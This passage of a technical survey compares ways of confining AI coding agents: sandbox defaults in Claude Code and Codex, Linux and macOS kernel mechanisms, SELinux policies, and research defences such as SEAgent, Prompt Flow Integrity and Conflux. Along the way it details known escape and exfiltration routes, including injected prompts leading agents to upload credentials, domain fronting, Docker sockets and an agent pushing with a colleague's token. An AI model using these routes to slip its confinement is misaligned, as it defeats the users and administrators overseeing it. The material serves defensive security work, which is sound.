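This protection gives the policy model less information than the agent has. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca has difficulty with a request such as carrying out the tasks in a manager's email, because the policy model can't read the email. The same problem arises when the coding agent learns about the date library from test output. Li and colleagues found that one defence, which fixed the permitted tools at the start, made agents fail most of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

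Deciding which text to trust is also hard. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, which is reasonable for a user's own documents, but a stranger may have named the files in a downloaded repository. The request can also contain an injection if the user pastes in a bug report. Noyan concedes that the classifier will over-grant when an attacker has influenced the task description. The ceiling still applies, but it has to cover all of a department's work, which is why it removed only 27.9% of the severity-weighted permissions.

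Even a well-chosen policy can permit an attack made up of allowed steps. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an agent under an attacker's influence could predict Conseca's policy and propose a series of actions that each look harmless. Conseca checks each action separately, so it would not detect their combined effect.

Progent accepts more risk by letting the permission policy change as the agent discovers new needs. A model first decides, without seeing the tool's output, whether the policy may need an update. If it does, a model reads the output in a second call and proposes the change. Injected text can influence that proposal, so the safety of an expansion depends on whoever approves it.

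That person needs a description of the request that the attacker did not write. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend building it from facts that the trusted permission service holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and what the session has already had access to. For the date library, the user would learn that an agent working on the calendar test has requested permission to read another of their projects. For the package, they would learn that the same agent has requested permission to connect to an address it has never used. The user can approve the first request with little risk if the library contains no secrets, but has good reason to check the address before approving the second.

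## What confinement do current agents run under?

Most coding agents in use in 2026 run every task with the same permissions, inside a sandbox where commands can write to the workspace and read most of the disk but need approval to use the network. OpenAI describes a similar default for its coding agent, Codex.

This boundary avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what an agent will need. When the coding agent traces the failing test to the date library in a neighbouring project, it can read the library without a prompt, but it can also read the user's private keys without a prompt.

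### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Codex turns its sandbox on automatically. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to turn its sandbox on with the command `/sandbox`. Until they do, Claude Code asks before it changes files or runs most commands.

The table gives the defaults from Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (as of 2 June 2026) and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (as of 7 June 2026). The limits are the same on Linux and macOS, though the mechanisms that enforce them differ.

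| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nearly the whole disk, including `~/.ssh` | Nearly the whole disk |
| Write | The working directory | The workspace and temporary directories, except `.git` and Codex's own settings |
| Execute | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Network | No domain until the user approves it | Off until the user approves |
| If a command needs more | Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval |

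A later page in Chinese, OpenAI's *权限*, gave the same default for Codex on 3 September 2026.

Codex and Claude Code both stop sandboxed commands from editing the settings that define the sandbox. Codex also makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, so a prompt-injected agent cannot plant a hook or a connection command there. But Git stores new commits in `.git`, so Codex has to ask before it can commit its changes. When Claude Code works in a worktree, an extra working directory attached to a repository, it can write to the main repository's `.git` directory but not to the hooks or configuration there, so it can commit without asking.

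Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, which the agent program itself checks. A user can protect the `.ssh` directory from both the tools and shell commands with a permission rule that denies reading it, because Claude Code also applies such rules to the sandbox. Commands also inherit the user's environment variables by default, including any passwords or tokens stored in them.

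Users of either product can narrow what the agent reads. In Claude Code, they can block access to the home directory except for the current project. OpenAI's *Permissions*, as it stood on 2 July 2026, describes a test version of named profiles for Codex. One example profile blocks the whole disk except the workspace and a minimal set of system files. Another blocks workspace files whose names end in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Under a profile like the first, the agent cannot read the date library, so the user has to anticipate that need or respond to a request for access.

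Such settings need testing. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's Codex users, reports that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. The guide does not explain why. The profiles described in July would produce the same result if any configuration file still contained the older `sandbox_mode` setting, because Codex then normally ignores the profile, including its rules against reading.

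### Landlock, seccomp, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

Linux lets an ordinary process restrict itself without root. With Landlock, it does so in three steps:

1. The process lists the kinds of access it wants to control, such as reading and writing files.
2. It adds rules that allow some of that access in particular directory trees.
3. It asks the kernel to apply the rules. From then on, the kernel denies any listed kind of access that no rule allows.

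The process cannot undo this, and every program it starts inherits the limit. It can add further sets of rules, but they can only reduce its access. If *L₁*, …, *Lₙ* are the accesses that each set allows, the process keeps

*L₁* ∩ … ∩ *Lₙ*.

A launcher can therefore restrict itself to one project and then run the agent's command. It should close any sensitive files first, because Landlock, unlike SELinux, does not restrict access to files that are already open.

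Newer kernels let Landlock restrict TCP ports too but, like SELinux's port rules, these do not identify the server.

A seccomp filter can check which system call a process makes and the numbers it passes, but it can't read a file name that one of those numbers points to in memory. It can therefore stop a process from creating internet sockets, but it can't allow access to one file and deny access to another. Landlock can, so the two work well together. Codex used both on Linux in November 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025).

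By June 2026 Codex had moved to a program called bubblewrap, with Landlock as a fallback. Landlock makes some exceptions awkward. A rule that allows writing to the project also covers everything below it, including `.git`, and no later rule in the set can take that back. Bubblewrap solves this with namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the machine, such as its own arrangement of directories or its own network connections. For a Codex command, it works like this:

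1. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace, which lets it rearrange directories without root, and a mount namespace, which keeps the new arrangement from affecting other programs.
2. It mounts the whole disk read-only.
3. It mounts the workspace again, this time writable.
4. It mounts `.git` read-only on top of the workspace.
5. A helper sets `no_new_privs` and installs a seccomp filter that blocks network access.
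6. The helper executes the command, and everything the command starts has the same limits.

Bubblewrap can also leave a directory out of the sandbox. The agent then gets "No such file or directory" instead of "Permission denied", and may conclude that the date library is missing and try to download it.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox. Codex passes a profile of rules to `sandbox-exec`, which applies them and runs the command. The kernel enforces the profile on that command and its child processes. Seatbelt rules can deny access to part of a directory that another rule allows, so they can protect `.git` without extra mounts.

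Claude Code filters network access by domain, forcing all traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host name but does not decrypt the connection. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might therefore use domain fronting, which means naming an approved host to reach a different one behind the same provider. An administrator can substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Codex also has a proxy, but it is off by default. If a user sets `network_access = true` to install one package and doesn't turn on the proxy, every command in the workspace can connect to any server.

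Local connections need limits as well. Docker, which runs containers, usually has root privileges and takes requests through a local socket. A command that can reach this socket can make Docker start a container with the whole disk mounted in it. Claude Code blocks such sockets on Linux with a seccomp filter, but installing the filter is optional.

### Who can turn the limits off

The kernel enforces a self-imposed limit as strictly as it enforces an SELinux policy, but the two differ in who decides whether the limit applies. With Landlock, bubblewrap or Seatbelt, the program that starts the command decides, and the user can usually tell it not to apply the limit. For example, Codex's `--yolo` option removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. With SELinux, the limit applies whatever options the user chooses, provided the administrator's policy puts the agent in `agent_t` and gives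 the user no other way to run it.

The agent program may also fail to apply its own limit. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning by default and runs commands without a sandbox. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would instead refuse to run, which administrators can require with `failIfUnavailable`. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy.

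A limit that an agent program imposes on itself also takes effect only after the program has started. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of flaws in code that Claude Code ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer opened a repository that had a hook in its settings file, and Claude Code ran the hook at start-up before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by delaying the project's settings until after the question. A domain transition would have confined the hook even without the fix, because SELinux applies the new domain as the agent program starts, before the program reads anything.

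Companies can send managed settings to their developers' machines, and these take priority in the agent program. They are enforced only within that program, so a developer who is free to install software can run a different agent. The settings may also leave gaps. Claude Code merges lists from different sources, so a developer can add programs to `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and an administrator cannot lock that list. Codex administrators can restrict which profiles users may choose. OpenAI uses such requirements for its own staff, allowing some domains automatically and blocking the text-sharing site pastebin.com.

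An administrator can combine a mandatory SELinux policy with a self-imposed sandbox, so that a request succeeds only if the ordinary permission check, the policy and the sandbox all allow it. SELinux can protect the private keys by label in every session, and the sandbox can restrict writes to today's workspace without relabelling files. The policy must let the agent's launcher create namespaces and mount directories, and `no_new_privs` can still block the transition to the push helper.

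On Ubuntu, the two kinds of limit conflict. Since version 24.04, the default AppArmor policy has stopped bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. Anthropic tells users to add an AppArmor profile that exempts only bubblewrap. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of 5 June 2026, gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's solution is closer to least privilege, though other programs can still use the exemption by starting bubblewrap.

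### SELinux and containers

SELinux often confines an agent only because the agent runs in a container, which is a set of processes with its own namespaces and its own copy of the system's files. On Fedora and Red Hat systems, Podman, a program for running containers, normally runs these processes in the `container_t` domain, which can write to files of type `container_file_t`. Each container also has a pair of categories that separates it from the others. If a user mounts their home directory in the container by mistake, the agent still can't read the private keys in it, because the keys have a different type.

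The same rule blocks the project directory. To share it, the user adds the `:Z` option, and Podman relabels the directory for that container. If the user does this to the whole home directory, the private keys get the new label too, and SELinux no longer protects them. Some users instead turn off the label check for a container, which removes the protection for everything mounted in it.

`container_t` is a general SELinux type that also covers databases, web servers and build jobs, so it allows network connections and does not distinguish a coding agent from its test runner. No major Linux distribution appears to ship an SELinux policy written for coding agents. An agent started from an ordinary Fedora shell without a container runs in `unconfined_t`, where only file permissions and the agent's own sandbox limit it.

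### What approval figures can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from the company's own telemetry, and the article doesn't give the number of users or the period covered. Anthropic also reports that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. That figure first appeared in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), where the company attributed it to internal usage, and Anthropic's engineers may not work like other users.

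The approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a careful person would refuse 10 of them. One user refuses those 10 and also 60 harmless requests. Another refuses 70 at random, which on average include 0.7 of the 10. Both users approve 93% of requests. To measure attention, researchers would need to know how often users approve requests that they should refuse.

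Anthropic also says that users pay less attention to each approval prompt as they see more of them. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, so they may be supervising differently rather than less. Interrupting works only if users notice a problem before it causes damage, and Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more complicated commands.

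The 84% figure measures convenience, since a sandbox that allowed everything would remove all the prompts. In the example, a real sandbox would still prompt the user for 160 of the 1,000 requests. If all 10 harmful requests crossed the sandbox boundary, they would make up 6.25% of the prompts instead of 1%, and users might look more closely. But users get no prompt for actions that stay inside the boundary, such as deleting the failing test or reading a private key.

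In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that limiting file access and outgoing traffic is the only defence that works against this attack, because the instruction came from the user. By default, though, Anthropic's own sandbox lets commands read the credentials file. The only remaining barrier is that the user must approve connections to new domains, and this user has just been persuaded to run the task.

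Both companies also let a model review requests in place of the user. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Codex's reviewer is off by default and considers only requests that already need approval. Neither reviewer changes what the sandbox allows. Auto mode does save work, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", with settings that need adjusting for each new capability.

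### A survey of permission systems

Michael and Roesner (2026) studied how users tell agents what they may do. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, published in July, they reviewed 21 systems from research papers and open-source projects. They also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex.

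Twelve of the 21 systems were designed to reduce the work of setting permissions, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven based their rules on a formal method, such as a typed policy language. Twelve enforced the rules without leaving the decision to a language model. No system did all three. AC4A came close but did not define its formal rules concretely, and PRUDENTIA asked the user too often. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions, although an open-ended task needs such changes during the work.

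The commercial agents were better at letting users update permissions, but most relied on frequent prompts. When they did not ask the user, they tended to leave the decision to a model that the user could barely control. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", and it still created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed `approvalRequired: false`. A draft does little harm, but the label had led the user to expect a prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. In Claude Cowork, users could not revoke a session's access to a folder.

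Michael and Roesner's findings show that users can misjudge an agent's permissions even when the interface has a setting for them. They did not examine the operating-system limits, so their findings do not show what the agents could have accessed. These observations were also made from outside closed products, which may have changed since.

### Different limits for each command

Claude Code and Codex normally apply the same limits to every command in a session. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that installing a package requires the network, while running the tests afterwards usually does not. Wang and Zheng designed a faster sandbox that can give each command its own limits.

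Sandlock divides its rules by whether they can be settled before a command starts. The user can list the readable and writable directories in advance, so Landlock and seccomp enforce those limits in the kernel. When a decision depends on what the command does, such as which server it contacts, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox.

Suppose a test tries to connect to a server:

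1. The test calls `connect`, and the kernel pauses it.
2. The supervisor copies the address from the test's memory and compares the copy with the list of allowed servers.
3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its copy of the address and a duplicate of the test's socket.
4. The test resumes with a connected socket, or with an error if the supervisor refused.

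The supervisor does not let the original call continue, because the kernel would then read the address again, and another thread of the test could have replaced it with an attacker's address after the check.

The supervisor can also tighten the limits during a run. For example, when it detects the test runner starting, it can withdraw the network access that the package installer needed. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to block it, since hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool. A matching name only triggers limits that the kernel or the supervisor enforces.

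Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start. In the researchers' test, starting a command in Docker took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so the short delay makes it practical to create a new sandbox for each one. All ten of the researchers' checks, such as trying to read outside the allowed directories, had the right outcome. But the evaluation is preliminary, because it used one workstation and tested whether the rules work as written, without testing them against a determined attacker.

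Sandlock can also filter web requests by method, host and path if the command accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt its traffic. A rule could allow pushes to the calendar project's repository and refuse pushes to other repositories on the same server. It could not distinguish an ordinary push from a forced one, because the difference is in the request body.

A task can also run as a pipeline of separate sandboxes. One stage reads private data without network access, and a later stage has network access but receives only what the first stage sends. This splits up the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication. The pipeline doesn't check what passes between the stages, and the developer has to find a way to divide the work. The coding agent's work would be hard to divide, because the agent reads the bug report and the source code together to find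 the fault.

Other designs keep real credentials away from the agent. In Claude Code's web version, Git inside the sandbox has a limited credential that works only with a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the repository and the branch, attaches the real token and sends the push to GitHub. It does the same job as the push helper, but as a separate service. Nono, an open-source sandbox, also uses a credential proxy and assigns authority to each tool call. NVIDIA's OpenShell fixes an agent's file limits when the sandbox starts but lets an operator change the network rules while the agent works.

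Codex's cloud version grants different permissions during set-up and during the agent's work. The set-up phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This suits projects whose dependencies are known in advance. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, the user has to allow network access or run the set-up again.

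### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. Processes in bubblewrap or an ordinary container share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let an attacker out. An attacker who has taken over a virtual machine's kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the program that runs the machine, to escape. Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend small virtual machines for hostile programs from different customers.

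Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine because most of its users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge shell commands. The machine contains the folder the user selected and Cowork's settings folder, but no other host files. Passwords stay in the host's keychain. The table compares this arrangement with the default sandboxes, assuming the user has shared only the calendar project.

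| What the agent's command attempts | Claude Code or Codex sandbox | Virtual machine with the project shared |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's private key | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read the date library in the next project | Succeeds | Fails |
| Edit the date library | Needs approval | Fails |
| Read a database password in the project | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete the failing test | Succeeds | Succeeds |

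The virtual machine protects the key because nobody shared the folder that holds it. A container or bubblewrap sharing the same folders would also keep the key out, though with a weaker barrier. The virtual machine's separate kernel doesn't limit what the agent may do inside the shared folder. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent write but not delete. These modes apply to a whole folder, though, and an agent that can't delete a test may still be able to replace its contents.

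Running an agent in a virtual machine has drawbacks. When Anthropic ran the entire agent inside one, any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop to the host but kept running commands in the virtual machine. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some need to reach programs there, so the virtual machine no longer confines those servers. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and administrators have to collect event logs afterwards.

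A virtual machine also needs network rules. Cowork's first rules left a way to steal files because they allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the shared folder could contain instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list. Filtering by URL path would not have helped, because a legitimate upload can go to the same address and differ only in the key. Anthropic added a proxy that rejects any request to its servers that lacks the session token issued to that virtual machine.

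## Can mandatory rules follow data across files and tool calls?

The coding agent can stay within its permissions and still cause harm through a file it edits. If a prompt injection leads it to add a malicious line to the project's build script, the line may do nothing until the user runs the script from their own shell, which can read the private keys. The policy limits the process that wrote the line, but it also needs to limit what more trusted programs do with the file.

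### Sending the agent's files through a checking program

*A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (Boebert and Kain, 1985), which proposed type enforcement, described a way to do this called an assured pipeline. Types force data to pass through a chosen program before it can reach its destination. A common example is a printer that must mark every page with the document's classification. Marked and unmarked documents have different types. The printer's domain can read only marked documents, and only the marking program can turn unmarked documents into marked ones. The marking program may still have bugs, but people can examine one small program much more thoroughly than every program that prints.

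For the coding agent, the policy can give new files the type `agent_output_t` and let only a review program, running in `review_t`, release them:

```
# New files that the agent creates in the project
type_transition agent_t project_t:file agent_output_t;
allow agent_t agent_output_t:file { create open read write append
                                    rename unlink getattr };

# Only the review program may release them
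allow review_t agent_output_t:file { open read getattr relabelfrom };
allow review_t project_t:file { getattr relabelto };
neverallow { domain -review_t } agent_output_t:file relabelfrom;
```

The first rule sets the type of each new file. The last makes the policy compiler reject any later rule that would let another domain relabel the agent's files. A new build script then goes through these steps:

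1. The agent creates `build.sh`, which gets the type `agent_output_t`.
2. The user tries to run it. The kernel refuses, because no allow rule lets `user_t` execute that type.
3. The user starts the review program, which displays the script and asks for approval.
4. If the user approves, the review program changes the type to `project_t`, and the user can run the script.

Denying `execute` is not enough, because the user can still run the script with `sh build.sh`, which needs only read permission. A compiler run from the user's shell could also read the agent's source code and produce a program with an ordinary type. The policy therefore has to deny `user_t` read access to the agent's files too, and the user has to inspect them with a viewer that runs in its own domain. This is inconvenient because the user's usual editor can't open a file until the review program has released it.

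The review should begin only after the agent's processes have stopped, so that none of them can change a file after the check. The kernel can guarantee that every file goes through the review program, but the protection still depends on how carefully the files are reviewed. A user who approves a 400-line script without reading it also releases any malicious line in it.

### Existing files keep their types

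A `type_transition` rule for files applies only when a process creates a file. If the agent opens an existing build script and rewrites every line, the script keeps the type `project_t`, and the user's shell can run it. Most bug fixes change existing files, so the pipeline would miss much of the agent's work.

The administrator could withdraw the agent's permission to write to `project_t`. The agent would then have to create a new file and rename it over the old one, as many text editors do when they save. The replacement would have the type `agent_output_t`, but any tool that modifies files in place would fail.

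A separate copy of the project avoids this problem. Before the agent starts, the launcher copies the project and labels every file in the copy `agent_output_t`. The agent can edit those files freely. Afterwards, the review program compares the copy with the original and transfers only the changes the user approves. The original remains usable while the agent works.

### Where kernel labels stop

A file's type does not record where its contents came from. If the agent reads a confidential design document and copies a paragraph into a source file, the source file gets the same type as the rest of the agent's output.

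*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that depend on what an agent has already done. One rule lets an agent use the network until it reads a sensitive file, and blocks outgoing connections after that. This is less restrictive than denying network access from the start, since the agent may never need the file. The rule doesn't suit the coding agent if the project's source code is sensitive, because the agent has to read the code before it can push a fix.

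Mandatory rules are harder to apply to remote services. As with a browser, the kernel can't distinguish reading mail from sending it if both use the same encrypted connection. A file also loses its type when the agent uploads it to online storage. If another program downloads it later, the new copy gets a type unrelated to the original's.

Services can make some of these distinctions themselves. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) notes that access tokens for services such as Google Drive can be limited to particular files or to reading. A mail token without permission to send would stop the agent from sending any mail. But if the user wants the agent to send a summary of the week's bug fixes, the token must allow sending, and it can't prevent the agent from including a password in the message. Preventing this requires a rule about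 where the message's contents came from. The program that runs the agent's tool calls can enforce such a rule because every tool result and every new call passes through it.

### Labels and flows in SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control system that works at this level. Its policy language is modelled on SELinux's. It labels tools, agents and retrieval databases, from which an agent fetches passages related to a request.

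| Item | Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external, physical |
| | Action | Read, write, execute |
| | Sensitivity of the operation | Low, moderate, high |
| | Integrity of its output | Trusted, unfiltered |
| | Privacy of its output | General, personal |
| Agent | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |
| Retrieval database | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |
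| | Privacy | General, personal |

"Unfiltered" content may include hostile text because nobody has verified it. A tool that unlocks a door is physical, and its sensitivity is high because misuse could endanger someone.

SEAgent tracks flows in a directed graph. For each request, the graph starts with an arrow from the user to the agent. SEAgent adds an arrow from the agent to each tool call, and another back to the agent when the tool returns a result. Retrieved passages and messages between agents add arrows too. SEAgent treats everything that reached the agent as a possible influence on the agent's next call, without trying to identify which words influenced the model.

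Before each call runs, SEAgent searches the graph for paths that match its rules. A rule has three lines. The goal is to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The path describes a flow, and the last line sets conditions on the labels. This rule, adapted from one that the researchers wrote for email, would stop the coding agent from pushing after it had read sensitive personal data:

```
Goal  deny
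Path  tool:$source -> * -> tool:push
Rule  source.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND source.sensitivity=="HIGH"
```

The asterisk stands for any item in between, such as the agent. Progent's rules check a call's tool and arguments, whereas this rule also depends on what the agent did before the call.

SEAgent applies the most specific rule that matches a call. Unlike SELinux, it allows the call if no rule matches, so a call goes through if someone forgot to write the rule that would block it. When SEAgent prompts the user about a call, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception, so one hasty choice can weaken the policy for every later request.

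At the end of each request, SEAgent clears both the agent's context and the graph. If it cleared only the graph, a hostile web page could remain in the context and influence the next request unnoticed. A separate model selects the earlier messages and results that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores them with the arrows from their sources.

### Five routes to an unauthorised action

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to carry out the user's request. They admit that a defence often can't know this set in advance. SEAgent's rules therefore look for suspicious flows, and the researchers distinguish five routes that an attacker might use:

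- A malicious user gives the agent an instruction directly.
- A tool returns text that contains an instruction, such as a web page or an email.
- A retrieval database returns a passage that an attacker planted.
- One agent persuades another, more privileged agent to act.
- An agent from an unverified supplier calls a sensitive tool itself.

SEAgent counters the first by keeping each user's context and history separate, and the others with rules. In one test, a user installs a search agent with hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it messages a trusted agent that does. The trusted agent would then unlock the door, acting as a confused deputy, but SEAgent denies the call because the path to the lock begins at an unfiltered agent.

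The researchers assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to, but an agent can also do so by mistake or on its own initiative. When the coding agent pushes with a colleague's token because its own was rejected, the graph may contain no untrusted source, so the published rules would allow the push.

### What the tests of SEAgent found

The researchers tested SEAgent against hostile tool results on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, and adapted InjecAgent to also test planted database passages. They compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Ranges cover different kinds of harm and, for IsolateGPT, different places where the planted passage entered the system.

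| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all suites | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful action | 7.19–21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.32–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, planted passage | 49.67–80.00% | 3.27–54.55% | 0% |

These are good results for the two routes that the benchmarks cover, but the only evidence on attacks through other agents is the door lock case. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks and don't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent completed under the rules. The 0% figures therefore don't show how much legitimate work the same rules would have blocked in that setting.

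The researchers tested SEAgent on API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools, after turning each conversation into a single request. SEAgent got 74.73% of tool calls right in one-tool tasks, compared with 70.33% for the undefended agent. It did worse on two-tool tasks, at 71.34% compared with 79.27%, and slightly better on tasks with three or more tools. Both agents took about the same time. The rules wrongly blocked two tasks because the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker's text through, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

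Overall accuracy was 68.29% with SEAgent and its memory component switched on, compared with 72.97% without SEAgent. The researchers call this overall difference modest, but accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50%. One-tool tasks used about 35% more text and took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83.

In longer tasks with several agents, SEAgent cut the amount of text by 32% in travel planning and 39% in mortgage advice, and the agents met more of their goals. But in these runs a language model simulated the tools, and the researchers applied no labels and enforced no rules. The figures therefore measure the memory component and can't show how the rules affect work among several agents.

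### Who writes the labels

A rule fails if the labels it relies on are wrong. To test whether a model could write the labels, Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and people independently label InjecAgent's 80 tools. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity labels. In the published list, the model and the people differ on at least one label for about 17 of the 80 tools. The researchers used the human labels wherever the two disagreed.

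Some of these corrections determine whether a rule applies. The model labeled a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the people chose moderate because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. The rule against hostile tool results doesn't cover low-sensitivity operations, so the model's label would have let an attacker direct the agent to such a site.

The hardest tool to label is the shell, on which the coding agent depends most. The published labels describe it as local and highly sensitive, with output that is unfiltered but general. Combined with the published rules, these labels have three odd consequences:

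- After the agent reads a bug report from an external site, the rules deny every shell command, even one that lists files.
- If the agent downloads a hostile page through the shell, the rule against hostile external text does not apply, because the shell counts as a local tool.
- If the agent prints a private key through the shell, the rule against emailing personal data does not apply, because the shell's output counts as general. The model had labelled it personal, and the human label replaced that.

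SEAgent can also match patterns in a tool's arguments, so a developer could write separate rules for particular commands. But a command can do things that its arguments don't show. Labels of this kind suit tools with one narrow job, such as paying a bill. An agent that works through a shell would need labels on the files and connections its commands use, which SELinux can supply for local resources.

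### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

Some defences have one model plan all the tool calls from the user's request alone, so that hostile text can't add a step. Ji and colleagues bypassed one of these defences, CaMeL, without changing its plan. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an identity number in a recent message. The attacker's text in that message replaced the daughter's number with the attacker's own. The agent made the planned calls in the planned order, but gave access to the attacker.

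Kim and colleagues' system, Prompt Flow Integrity, checks for this kind of flow. A trusted agent with the user's full permissions plans the work. In place of untrusted text, it receives a placeholder such as `#DATA0`, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs a fact from the text, an untrusted agent with few permissions reads the text and returns the answer as another placeholder. The system alerts the user when a placeholder goes to a privileged tool or into the final answer. It also asks the user before letting the trusted agent read untrusted text as instructions.

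On AgentDojo, an undefended agent completed 12.37% of tasks without falling for an attack, and Prompt Flow Integrity raised this to 61.86%. No attack succeeded, but the researchers counted any attack that triggered a user alert as failed, because the user might refuse. A user who approved every alert would still let attacks through. The system produced 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every call. It also used 91% more text on AgentDojo and 254% more on a set of shell tasks. A coding agent would need the user's approval before following the steps in a stranger's bug report, which is often the first thing it has to do.

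### Allowing only what every influence may do

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) allows an action only if every principal who wrote information that influenced it could take the action themselves. A principal is a person or agent who can write information, and each principal's permissions come from the organisation's existing access control system. This approach avoids the need to label each source as trusted or untrusted.

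Suppose the user asks the coding agent to fix a bug in a public project. The agent reads a note from a colleague and then a bug report from a stranger.

| Action | User | Colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change for review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push to a branch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish a release | Yes | No | No |

If *P(u)* is the set of actions that principal *u* may take, an agent influenced by the principals in a set *X* may take only the actions in the intersection of their permission sets:

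*Permitted(X)* = ⋂ *P(u)*, for all *u* in *X*.

On the user's instructions alone, the agent may take all three actions. After it reads the colleague's note, it may propose a change or push:

{propose, push, publish} ∩ {propose, push} = {propose, push}.

After it reads the stranger's report, it may only propose a change:

{propose, push} ∩ {propose} = {propose}.

This result is sensible because the stranger could have proposed the same change, and somebody would have reviewed it. Conflux reaches it without determining whether the report contains a prompt injection.

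The rule also follows data through files. When the agent writes a patch, the patch inherits the limits on everyone who influenced it. A release agent that later reads the patch inherits those limits too, so it can't publish, because neither the colleague nor the stranger may publish. Conflux would therefore stop a hostile bug report from reaching customers through the two agents.

### What Conflux assumes

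Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents escalation under five assumptions. They regard accurate provenance, the record of where information came from, as the most contestable. This record has to include everyone who influenced the model's choice. If the user copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system records only the user as its author, the calculation omits the stranger and the agent may publish. Conflux refuses to act when an input has no known author, so a coding agent that reads an anonymous web page could be unable to continue.

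A correct list of authors may still omit someone who influenced the agent. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker who controls a gateway delivers an honest message but holds back another that contradicts it. This changes what the agent will do, even though the attacker has written nothing. The proof covers such a case only if the records also name whoever controls the gateway.

Tests of Conflux so far are limited. In the AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data, so Conflux had no harmful actions to block. Other checks used small formal models of the defence, and one of the main models has a single principal and a single action. These checks can reveal errors in the rule's logic, but they can't show whether a working agent would be safe or useful.

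### Restrictions that accumulate

Reading another source can never give an agent more permissions under Conflux:

if *X* ⊆ *Y*, then *Permitted(Y)* ⊆ *Permitted(X)*.

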